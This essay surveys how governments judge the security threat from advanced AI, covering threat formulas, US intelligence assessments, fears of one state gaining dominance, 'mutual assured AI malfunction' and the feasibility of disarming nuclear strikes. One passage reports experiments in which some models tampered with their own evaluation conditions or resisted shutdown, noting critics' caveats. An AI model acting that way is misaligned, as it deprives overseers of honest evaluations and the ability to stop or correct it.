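# How States Judge the Security Threat from Advanced AI Systems

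## How states judge threats: capability, intention and number

Threat assessment is a government's judgement of who or what could harm it, how badly, and how likely that is. Intelligence services and defence ministries have long made such judgements about armies, missile programmes and terrorist groups. They now also have to make them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. The same model that helps a hospital repair its software can help a thief break into it.

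A government facing an advanced AI system has to decide whether the system is a security threat and, if so, whether to respond alone or with other states. Many of the concepts officials use to make these decisions date from the Cold War. They are simple, and they fit AI less well than they fit tanks and missiles.

### Capability times intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published an article on the arms race that put the perception of threat into one line:

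> Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is what an actor can do if it tries, and intent is what it aims to do. *The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough) traces the rule "threat = capability × intent" to Singer's line. Defence analysts still use the rule. Because the two factors are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero, so a government can in principle end a threat by disarming its adversary or by making peace with it. Singer proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations, but they never did. Greenhough points out that the Soviet threat ended because the Soviet Union fell and its intent disappeared with it, though the weapons remained.

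The word "estimated" matters too, because states cannot observe an adversary's intent directly. Britain uses much the same two factors to rate the danger of terrorism. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* lists terrorists' capability and intentions, along with the timescale and the available intelligence, which is often fragmentary.

Multiplying capability by intent can hide differences between states. Suppose an analyst scores both from 0 to 1 for two foreign states, one strong and friendly, the other weak and resentful.

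| | Capability | Intent | Threat | Threat if intent rises by 0.1 | Threat if capability falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, friendly state | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Weak, resentful state | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Both states score 0.09, but they call for different policies. A small turn for the worse in the strong state's intent would double the threat, while an expensive campaign to hold back its technology would barely lower the score and might well damage the friendship. The sensible course is to keep up relations, ask for promises that inspectors can check, and build defences early, because a new leader can change a state's intent in a month and defences take years. With the weak state, a modest cut in capability would remove a third of the threat, so export controls or sanctions may be worth the trouble. An effort to settle the grievance may be worthwhile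 too, since on these numbers it would reduce the threat by the same amount.

The decimals are only an illustration. For the multiplication to make sense, a score of 0.6 for intent would have to mean twice as much hostility as 0.3, and there is no known way to measure hostility like that. Even without the numbers, the more capable an actor is, the more an error about its intent matters.

### Why the strongest state may not be the most threatening

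Another political scientist, Stephen Walt (1988), argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that states band together against the most threatening state, whereas the standard theory held that they do so against the strongest. He derived threat from four sources: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions as others perceive them. Aggregate power is a state's overall strength, which the National Defence College (2021) of the United Arab Emirates, in its summary of Walt, breaks down into size, population and economic capability. Offensive capability is narrower and covers only the means to attack.

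Walt cites the two world wars as evidence that power alone is a poor predictor of which side states will join. Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. In the Second, American, British and Russian defence spending exceeded Germany's by roughly 4.5 to 1. If states simply opposed the strongest side, some of these countries should have joined Germany. They opposed it because its conduct made it the more dangerous power, even though it was weaker.

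Walt's four sources of threat apply unevenly to AI. Aggregate power applies well enough, in the form of chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Proximity matters much less when the weapon is software. The malicious program NotPetya, for example, spread by itself through connected networks and did damage across borders, far beyond its original target. Offensive capability is hard to separate from peaceful capability, because a system that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Perceived intentions therefore matter more to the judgement than they did for Walt, and they are the hardest of the four to observe.

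*The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) found that a sense of national power makes people see more threat, apparently because it leads them to rely on gut feeling and prior beliefs. In its survey experiments in the United States and China, people asked to imagine leading a powerful country rated a neighbour's weapons programme as more threatening than people asked to imagine leading a weak one. Nobody has shown that this effect holds for AI, but if it does, the countries with the strongest AI industries may be the quickest to feel threatened by one another's industries. *How leaders perceive security dangers* (Oren, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that theories of threat perception treat leaders as processors of information and neglect how danger feels to them as it unfolds.

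### From threat to risk

A threat does harm only if it finds a weakness. Security agencies therefore often set threat inside a larger formula, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies it to AI. The federation is a think tank that nuclear scientists founded in 1945. Its formula runs:

> Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is again intent times capability. Vulnerability means the weak points in machines, institutions or people through which a threat can do harm. Consequence is the resulting harm, including any that spreads from the first failure to other systems.

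The longer formula is useful because it gives a government more factors it can act on. Vaccination sharply reduced the risk from polio by making people less vulnerable, though the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines between capitals made the superpowers less vulnerable to a misunderstanding when neither could do much about the other's intent or capability. The federation's clearest AI example is the cyberattack. AI helps an attacker who already means harm to scout a target and write the attack code faster and with less expertise, so capability rises while intent does not change. The vulnerability lies in old software and in staff who fall for a well-written message. The consequence may be one stolen database, or a failure that spreads across networks until a power company or a hospital stops working.

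The Federation of American Scientists warns against taking the risk formula literally, because its factors depend on one another. Halving vulnerability may not halve the risk, since attackers adapt and a new defence can move the weak point elsewhere. AI makes this problem worse by affecting all three factors at once. For example, a ministry that installs an AI system to detect intrusions may improve its detection but also give intruders a new target.

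### Number: holders, models and instances

Singer's formula has no term for the number of adversaries. Cold War analysts could do without one because only a few states had nuclear weapons, whereas AI spreads quickly across states, firms and private groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* draws this contrast explicitly. But there are at least three answers to how many AI systems exist, depending on what one counts.

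One can count the holders of an AI system, meaning the states, companies or groups that control it and can run it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers is the only holder, however many customers use the model. If the company publishes the model's trained parameters, known as weights, the model becomes open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can then run it, nobody can recall it, and the number of holders can grow from one to thousands in a week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

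One can also count models. Three laboratories that each train their own have made three models, probably with different skills and different flaws.

Another way to count AI systems is by instances, the running copies of a model. A single model can have thousands of instances at once, and all of them share its flaws. An agent is an instance that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Agents can affect each other as well as the outside world, and the outcome may be unstable even if each agent works properly alone. Automated trading programs already set off sudden market swings in this way.

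If ten thousand AI agents are probing a country's banks, how easily the government can stop them depends on where they are running. They might all be instances of one model on one company's servers, in which case a call to the company could stop them. But they might instead be copies of an open-weight model on ten thousand strangers' machines, with no central operator to call. An analyst who reports only the number of agents leaves out what the minister most needs to know, which is whether anyone can shut them all down.

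### Whose intention?

Singer and Walt attributed intention to states. An AI system's designer, its user and any state that holds it can have different intentions.

The designer may be a company that trains a model to find flaws in software so that the owners can repair them, while the user may be a spy who gives the model the same task in order to break in. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that groups linked to states use AI tools in cyber operations. It would be a mistake to infer from such an attack that the designer is hostile, or to trust the tool because its designer is friendly. The holder state's intention is separate from both the designer's and the user's. A defence ministry might take a model that a company built for office work and use it to pick targets, against the company's wishes and without the knowledge of the office workers who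 use it.

A system may also act in ways nobody asked for. In controlled experiments, some models tampered with the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted being shut down when researchers gave them a broad goal and the opportunity to do so. The Federation of American Scientists treats these results as early and limited evidence. Critics object that the settings were artificial, that the prompts sometimes invited the behaviour, and that a model's ability to act this way in a test is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

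The old formula, which multiplies capability by intent, comes closest to failing when the designer, the user and the holder state all mean well. Intent is then zero, so the formula gives no threat, whatever the system can do. One fix is to let the system's own behaviour stand in for intent, which makes the system an actor. Another is to reserve intent for people and count the system's bad behaviour under vulnerability, as a fault in something people own. The choice affects how a government responds, since it deters or disarms an actor but repairs a fault. The federation finds the same disagreement behind much of the wider debate. People who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology count humans and their institutions as the actors, while people who expect autonomous systems begin to count the systems too.

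### Regulation and security response, alone or together

Governments mostly handle dangerous technology through ordinary regulation, meaning standing rules that apply equally to every firm in an industry, with penalties published in advance. For example, California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models to write safety frameworks and report incidents, among other requirements. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A fixed threshold will stop matching the actual frontier as methods improve, so a state agency must review the definitions every year.

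A security response is an exceptional measure that a government takes on security grounds, such as an export order, sanctions, sabotage, force or an emergency agreement. It usually addresses a particular adversary or danger. The American controls that keep advanced chips from China, for example, are meant to limit a rival's access to computing power. A security response differs from regulation in that the government claims the normal rules are too slow or too weak for the case. The size of the feared harm does not distinguish the two, because regulation can also cover catastrophes. SB 53 is regulation, and according to the National Law Review, the catastrophes it covers start at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident.

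Governments make that claim with little evidence. The Cabinet Office's *Threat Levels* says that officials choose a response to terrorism knowing that their information may be incomplete. The problem is harder for AI because capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects arrives. Governments risk locking in ineffective measures if they act early and leaving their people exposed if they wait for proof.

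A response is national if one government can carry it out on its own authority, even when the effects fall abroad, as with an export order, and international if other states must agree or act. The nature of the danger often determines which kind can work. A government can order a company on its own soil to switch off a model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people in fifty countries have already copied. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues hold that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of the risks AI poses to whole societies.

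The response a government favors depends on where it thinks the main danger lies, and there are four main views. The most traditional is that AI strengthens a state's existing adversaries, so the old formula needs only a higher figure for capability. A second is that a single holder far ahead of the rest might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A third is that the danger comes from the number of holders as powerful systems spread, because among thousands a few will be hostile or careless. The fourth is that the main danger is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes, they cannot readily stop it, and there may be no enemy to deter.

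## The view that AI mainly strengthens existing adversaries

On this view, an advanced AI system is a tool for spies, soldiers, terrorists and thieves who already mean harm. Analysts who hold it start with the known adversaries and their aims, then ask what AI adds to each one's capability. Published assessments from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the eighteen US intelligence agencies, have mostly taken this approach.

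The White House took a similar view in its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, partly because it agreed with industry experts that AI with human-like general ability was at least decades away. It also argued that even if the fears were justified, the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund research on the rest. This second argument does not depend on when such AI arrives, and people who think AI mainly strengthens existing adversaries still rely on it.

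### Why start from the adversary

Many people could now use AI to help break into a power company's network, but few want to, and intelligence services have long experience of identifying those few by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and following money. If an assessment begins with hostile people, a minister can use it to decide whom to watch, deter or sanction, which may not be possible if it begins with the technology and lists the many things that could go wrong.

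Well-known attacks fit the view too. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). An espionage campaign followed in September 2025, which the AI company Anthropic called the first to be orchestrated by AI. In a letter about that campaign, Senators Hassan and Ernst asked for a robust response to "foreign adversaries deploying autonomous AI systems". They called the systems autonomous but still held the foreign adversary responsible. In both cases people chose the targets, and software did work that hackers used to do by hand.

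The weaknesses attackers exploit are also mostly old. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has argued that AI revealed long-standing problems in cybersecurity rather than creating new ones, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. If he is right, governments already know most of the remedies and need to apply them faster.

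AI may still change how adversaries rank. Suppose a small ransomware gang has a capability of 0.1 and an intent of 0.9. On Singer's formula it scores 0.09, the same as the strong, friendly state in the earlier example. If AI triples the gang's capability, its score rises to 0.27. The state's capability is already 0.9, so raising it to the maximum of 1 would increase the state's score only to 0.10. A tool that helps every actor can therefore increase the threat from weak, hostile ones the most. The Department of Homeland Security warned of this kind of change in June 2024, saying that AI could improve "malign actors'" ability to plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

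### The annual threat assessments from 2024 to 2026

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares ODNI's last three annual reports to Congress, which differ in where they place AI among threats to the United States. In the 2024 edition, ODNI described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and said it might help develop chemical weapons, or materials that would make the Chinese or Russian military more competitive. ODNI also expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. In a passage quoted by Taylor (2024) in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, ODNI raised a concern not tied to any particular adversary, that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that companies and governments would struggle to shape norms for them.

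ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) organizes threats "by actor or perpetrator", with chapters on adversaries and none on AI. Under China, ODNI judged that Beijing almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It added that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. Under Russia, it listed deepfakes and AI-enabled anti-drone equipment.

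ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), released on 18 March, gives AI its own heading in a chapter on technological challenges. ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor in the AI space", and says China aims to take over global leadership in AI by 2030. It attributes China's progress to a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and partnerships abroad. ODNI judges that American leadership in AI brings a first-mover advantage that other powers' progress is now challenging.

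The 2026 edition covers autonomy in weapons only briefly. ODNI notes that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that AI could make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It writes that such uses carry risks and require careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. In a separate passage on Ukraine, it observes that remotely operated and autonomous weapons have sped up adaptation, with each side devising new measures and countermeasures within weeks. ODNI also states that humans must keep control of the machines and of how AI is used.

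Analysts disagree about how much changed in the new edition. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, holds that the edition moves beyond the traditional method of judging what individual adversaries can do. Defense One reads it as treating AI less as an actor than as a force that shapes all the familiar threats. The edition's chapter on cyberattacks supports Defense One's reading, since it covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, ransomware groups and other criminals and activists but never mentions AI. However, Gabbard said in the Senate on the day of publication that AI would probably "accelerate the threats in the cyber domain".

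By 2026, the agencies had almost stopped describing disinformation as an AI threat. Their heads had spoken at length about fake content and elections in 2024, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in either at the 2026 hearing or in the report. China and Russia had not stopped using AI for propaganda, but the Trump administration and its party had spent the intervening two years dismantling American efforts against misinformation. A threat can therefore drop off the list because the government's priorities have changed.

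### The warnings of 2026

Three months after the annual assessment, the American cyber agencies issued a more urgent warning with their closest allies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The leaders of the five countries' cyber agencies signed a joint statement on 22 June 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the signatories, published it as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The leaders expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

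The signatories named no model, company or hostile state, referring only to "malicious actors" and "adversaries". They wrote that AI makes attacks easier to mount and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They urged business leaders to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for breaches. They conceded that none of this advice was new. In terms of the risk formula, almost all of it lowers vulnerability or limits the consequences. It does not address the attackers' intent, so a company can follow it without knowing who the attacker is.

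A week later, on 30 June, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a stronger comparison. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) recalled discussing frontier models with the president's security and economic advisers, and said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was speaking about competition with adversaries, and he argued that the CIA should adopt AI faster, since no approach to new technology is free of risk. Buying a new technology for the whole agency had once taken up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security check, and he wanted most purchases finished within six.

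Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but they also worried about accidents, unauthorised launches and false alarms, and negotiated with their enemies to make these less likely. In his speech, Ratcliffe discussed the race but not these risks or the negotiations, as one would expect from someone who thinks the main danger is an adversary getting ahead.

Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, has kept to the same view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026) records his written answers from July, before his confirmation. One question concerned a bill to ensure that Congress and the executive receive timely analysis of how adversaries seek to use advanced AI. Clayton promised to work with the committee so that adversaries "cannot use advanced AI models" and other new technologies to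 undermine national security. Neither the bill nor his answer mentions an AI system acting on its own. In October 2026 he said that AI "amplifies" cyber risks.

### Klippenstein's defence of restraint

The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, argued that the agencies have the danger about right. His essay of 14 September begins with the motives of companies that warn of catastrophe, which gain publicity and might benefit from licensing rules that only large firms could afford to meet. Prominent critics of those warnings, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, favour open-weight models, which such rules would hurt. Klippenstein also objects to making AI a matter of national security at all, because officials then treat it like nuclear weapons, as too important for the public to interfere with.

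Intelligence agencies also have a motive to exaggerate, as Klippenstein acknowledges, so their restraint carries some weight. He found only three sentences on the dangers of AI in the 2026 assessment, none of which mentioned extinction or superintelligence. He adds a list from the Department of Homeland Security: disinformation, cybercrime, extremist recruitment, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and tampering with AI systems' safety controls or training data. Nearly all of these problems existed before AI, and the last requires a human to do the tampering. He also cites the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy, which examined engineered pathogens, nuclear war and geoengineering as ways AI might cause human extinction. By his account, physical and operational constraints hinder all three.

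His reading oversimplifies the assessment. ODNI also warns that AI and quantum technology open new risks across domestic and national security, and that foreign progress in AI is eroding American advantages. Two of the three sentences he quotes are about keeping humans in control and reducing the risk of autonomy, rather than old threats that AI has magnified. Gabbard went further in her testimony, speaking of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". It is also hard to call the agencies calm when the head of the CIA has compared frontier models to nuclear weapons.

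The RAND passage he quotes only partly supports this view. RAND's researchers wrote that AI adds "entropy and chaos" to problems people already have, and that existing systems are enough to cause it. That is a reason to doubt that superintelligence is the only thing worth worrying about. But chaos can arise without anyone planning it, so a focus on adversaries is likely to miss it.

The assessment's silence about extinction is weak evidence that ODNI thinks it unlikely, because the assessment mainly covers threats in the next year. An agency could think a catastrophe likely in the 2030s and still leave it out. The one-year limit is not strict, since ODNI also forecasts in the same document that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. ODNI evidently looks further ahead when it can count the threat, and it has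 published no comparable forecast for AI.

### Harm that nobody intended

The most serious objection to the first view is that its method looks for hostile actors and can miss harm that nobody intended. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, ODNI describes the job of intelligence as giving early warning of "changes to adversary intent and capabilities". Suppose an American company's AI agent damages a hospital's network during an ordinary task, though its designer and user meant no harm and no foreign state was involved. Analysts watching Beijing and Moscow for hostile intent would have seen no warning signs. Afterwards they might still find a culprit, because sorting threats by perpetrator encourages people to look for one. A government that blames the wrong state may retaliate against it.

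US intelligence does consider unintended harm. The 2026 assessment covers Ebola, extreme weather that drives migration, and accidents at sea that could escalate into conflict. It also warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to the "unintentional release of pathogens". The format would allow a similar entry for AI, but what ODNI has written so far is thinner. In its sentence about keeping control of the machines, ODNI tells policymakers what they should do, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail, explain how the failure might happen or identify a sign to watch for. It supplies much more on Chinese cyberattacks and North Korean missiles.

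Defenders of the first view can reply that good defences work whatever the attacker's intention. An updated server resists an agent that nobody sent just as well as it resists one sent by a spy. This is a fair reply for attacks from outside, and it is the best reason to follow the Five Eyes advice whichever view one holds. But such defences do not help much when the agent is already inside the network because its owner gave it the passwords.

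The Strategic Futures Group, a longer-range office in ODNI's National Intelligence Council, might have filled the gap because its work included assessing trends in technology, but Gabbard abolished it. In July 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked Clayton whether he would reverse that decision. He answered that he did not yet know the details, and he did not promise to restore the group.

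## The view that one holder far ahead is the main danger

ODNI's 2026 assessment treats American leadership in AI as an advantage that foreign competitors are eroding. People who expect far more capable systems soon worry instead that a holder far enough ahead could stop competing with its rivals and start giving them orders. This is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires the holder to sustain the advantage indefinitely.

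Most of the famous leads in military history did not last indefinitely. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Those who fear a single leader think AI could produce a more lasting lead. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks.

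### How a lead of months could become dominance

In the usual account, AI takes over AI research, the leader pulls further ahead and develops new weapons, and rivals lose the power to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives one of the best-known versions. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now heads AI at Meta.

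"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times, which on paper equals a million researchers. A tenfold speed-up overall would be enough for the paper's argument, since it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This lower figure is sensible because experiments take chips and time, however many researchers there are. Reaching it would require AI to do the whole job, including deciding which experiments are worth running. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, but any part that still needs people will limit the overall pace.

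A lead of a few months matters much more once research speeds up. Suppose the leader reaches the tenfold speed-up six months before its rival. In those six months it makes five years of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability becomes ten times as large. Some expect the gap to keep growing, because the leader's better AI also does better research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the leader could also use its AI to interfere with the rival's development.

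This view assumes that progress does not level off and that the leader can keep its secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question both the size of the lead and its security. They number successive levels of AI capability and suppose that a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A rival could also steal the model, and few organisations can keep out a determined, well-funded state. The thief would still need enough chips to run as many instances as the owner.

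New weapons might also arrive quickly. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be by the end of that boat's service life.

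In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points out that turning a scientific result into a weapon still requires people to build factories, organise production and train forces, with thousands of small decisions and quarrels along the way. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

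Even formidable new weapons might leave a rival able to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". With subnuclear dominance, a state could wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack or overwhelm its army with drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would remove that ability, so the holder could make its lead permanent by forcing every other country to shut down its AI programme. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to subdue them unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

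### Wonder weapons and slower shifts in power

In March 2025 the RAND researcher Jim Mitre gave a Senate subcommittee a list of five problems that AGI would pose for national security. He and his colleague Joel Predd had published it the month before. In the testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), they are:

1. wonder weapons that suddenly give the first holder a large advantage
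2. systemic shifts in the balance of power
3. nonexperts who become able to develop weapons of mass destruction
4. artificial entities that act on their own
5. instability as countries and companies race

The fear of a single dominant holder is mainly about wonder weapons. Mitre's example is a cyber tool so good at finding flaws that one strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. That is a large advantage, but an enemy with nuclear weapons would still have them.

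Systemic shifts are slower, and a state could benefit from them without being the first to develop AGI. Mitre imagines a world where several armed forces have AGI and some use it better than others. AGI might favour those who hide over those who search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. He told the senators that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. A government worried about wonder weapons should watch foreign laboratories, while one worried about systemic shifts has more to gain from fixing its own procurement and training. In an interview with RAND, Mitre warned against concentrating on any one of the five problems. For instance, a crash programme to keep the American lead might spur China to race, which would add to the instability.

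*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies expert opinion and calls the view in this section the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect the first holder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power and keep the system under control. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, and humanity dies out or loses power for good. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without producing any technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

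Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Hendrycks and colleagues are a clear example. They describe superintelligence as a path to a monopoly on power, but they also think a state that let AI research run at full speed would most likely lose control of it. They want rivals to prevent the attempt, whether it would have led to a monopoly or to a loss of control.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

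Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that is behind in AI has reason to sabotage the leader's superintelligence project before it succeeds. If the leader loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if the leader keeps control, the lagging state is at its mercy. A leader that knows its rivals have this motive has reason not to attempt the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

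Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, but under MAIM a state would have to attack because of what it thinks a data centre is about to produce. It would need to detect the project, threaten it and, if the threat failed, disable it.

**Detecting the project.** Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy, and that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. But the spies also have to judge how capable the system is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. According to Pruet and colleagues, a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but solve it with more computing power, so the same stolen test results could lead to quite different judgements. Spies must also tell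 a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues would like to use inspections for this, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

The threat works only if the leader knows what would provoke an attack and believes that it would come. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make their escalation ladder clear in advance. It rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. They also favour covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives the saboteur cover. These two ideas are hard to combine, because sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault doesn't warn the victim off. Once both sides expect sabotage, they may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

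To disable a rival's AI project, an attack has to set it back a long way. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would do enough damage. An attack also has to come early, because once the system is trained, its owner can keep copies elsewhere that would survive the destruction of the data centre. But early on, the evidence is weakest and the project looks most like normal research. If research is running at ten times the old pace, a month's hesitation allows what used to be ten months of development.

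Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose nearly the opposite response to the danger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, because MAIM works only while each side can hurt the other's projects. A government cannot fully follow both pieces of advice. It should harden its data centres if it thinks an attack on them is the more likely disaster, and leave them exposed if it fears a runaway project more.

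### What a disarming strike would demand

The main objection to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage is that nuclear weapons would prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that to gain such an advantage, the leader must reduce the damage it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. It cites a forthcoming work by Coates, among others, for the claim that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold.

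Fearon thinks an AI boom could make America or China vastly richer but almost certainly wouldn't enable either to conquer the other. He uses North Korea to show how little power it takes to deter an invasion. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces protect it from a country with thousands more warheads. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war.

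To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its enemy's weapons, stop the enemy from ordering their use, or shoot them down in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, discussed these options in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

Submarines are the hardest target. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites searching for surface wakes to find them. The submarine's owner could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of the submarines is not enough.

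China and Russia also keep missiles on large trucks. AI should help find them, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, drive faster, or move at night and under cloud. These measures are cheap, and a country with poor AI can use them.

The table gives a rough idea of how good the attacker would have to be. It lists the chance that none of the hidden weapons survive, assuming the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one and that missing one makes it no more likely to miss another.

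| Chance of destroying each weapon | 20 hidden weapons | 100 hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still probably miss at least one. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine in the same way would improve the odds of destroying them all, because the attacks would tend to succeed or fail together. But one trick that fooled the new sensor might then save the whole fleet.

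Blocking the enemy's launch orders may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country seems to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect shield could smuggle nuclear devices into the shielded country instead.

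An attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. Operators improve an air traffic system by seeing it fail in small ways, but a disarming strike has to work the first time, against networks and hiding places that the attacker only partly knows. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who did would be taking a great risk.

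### The case that AI could still do it

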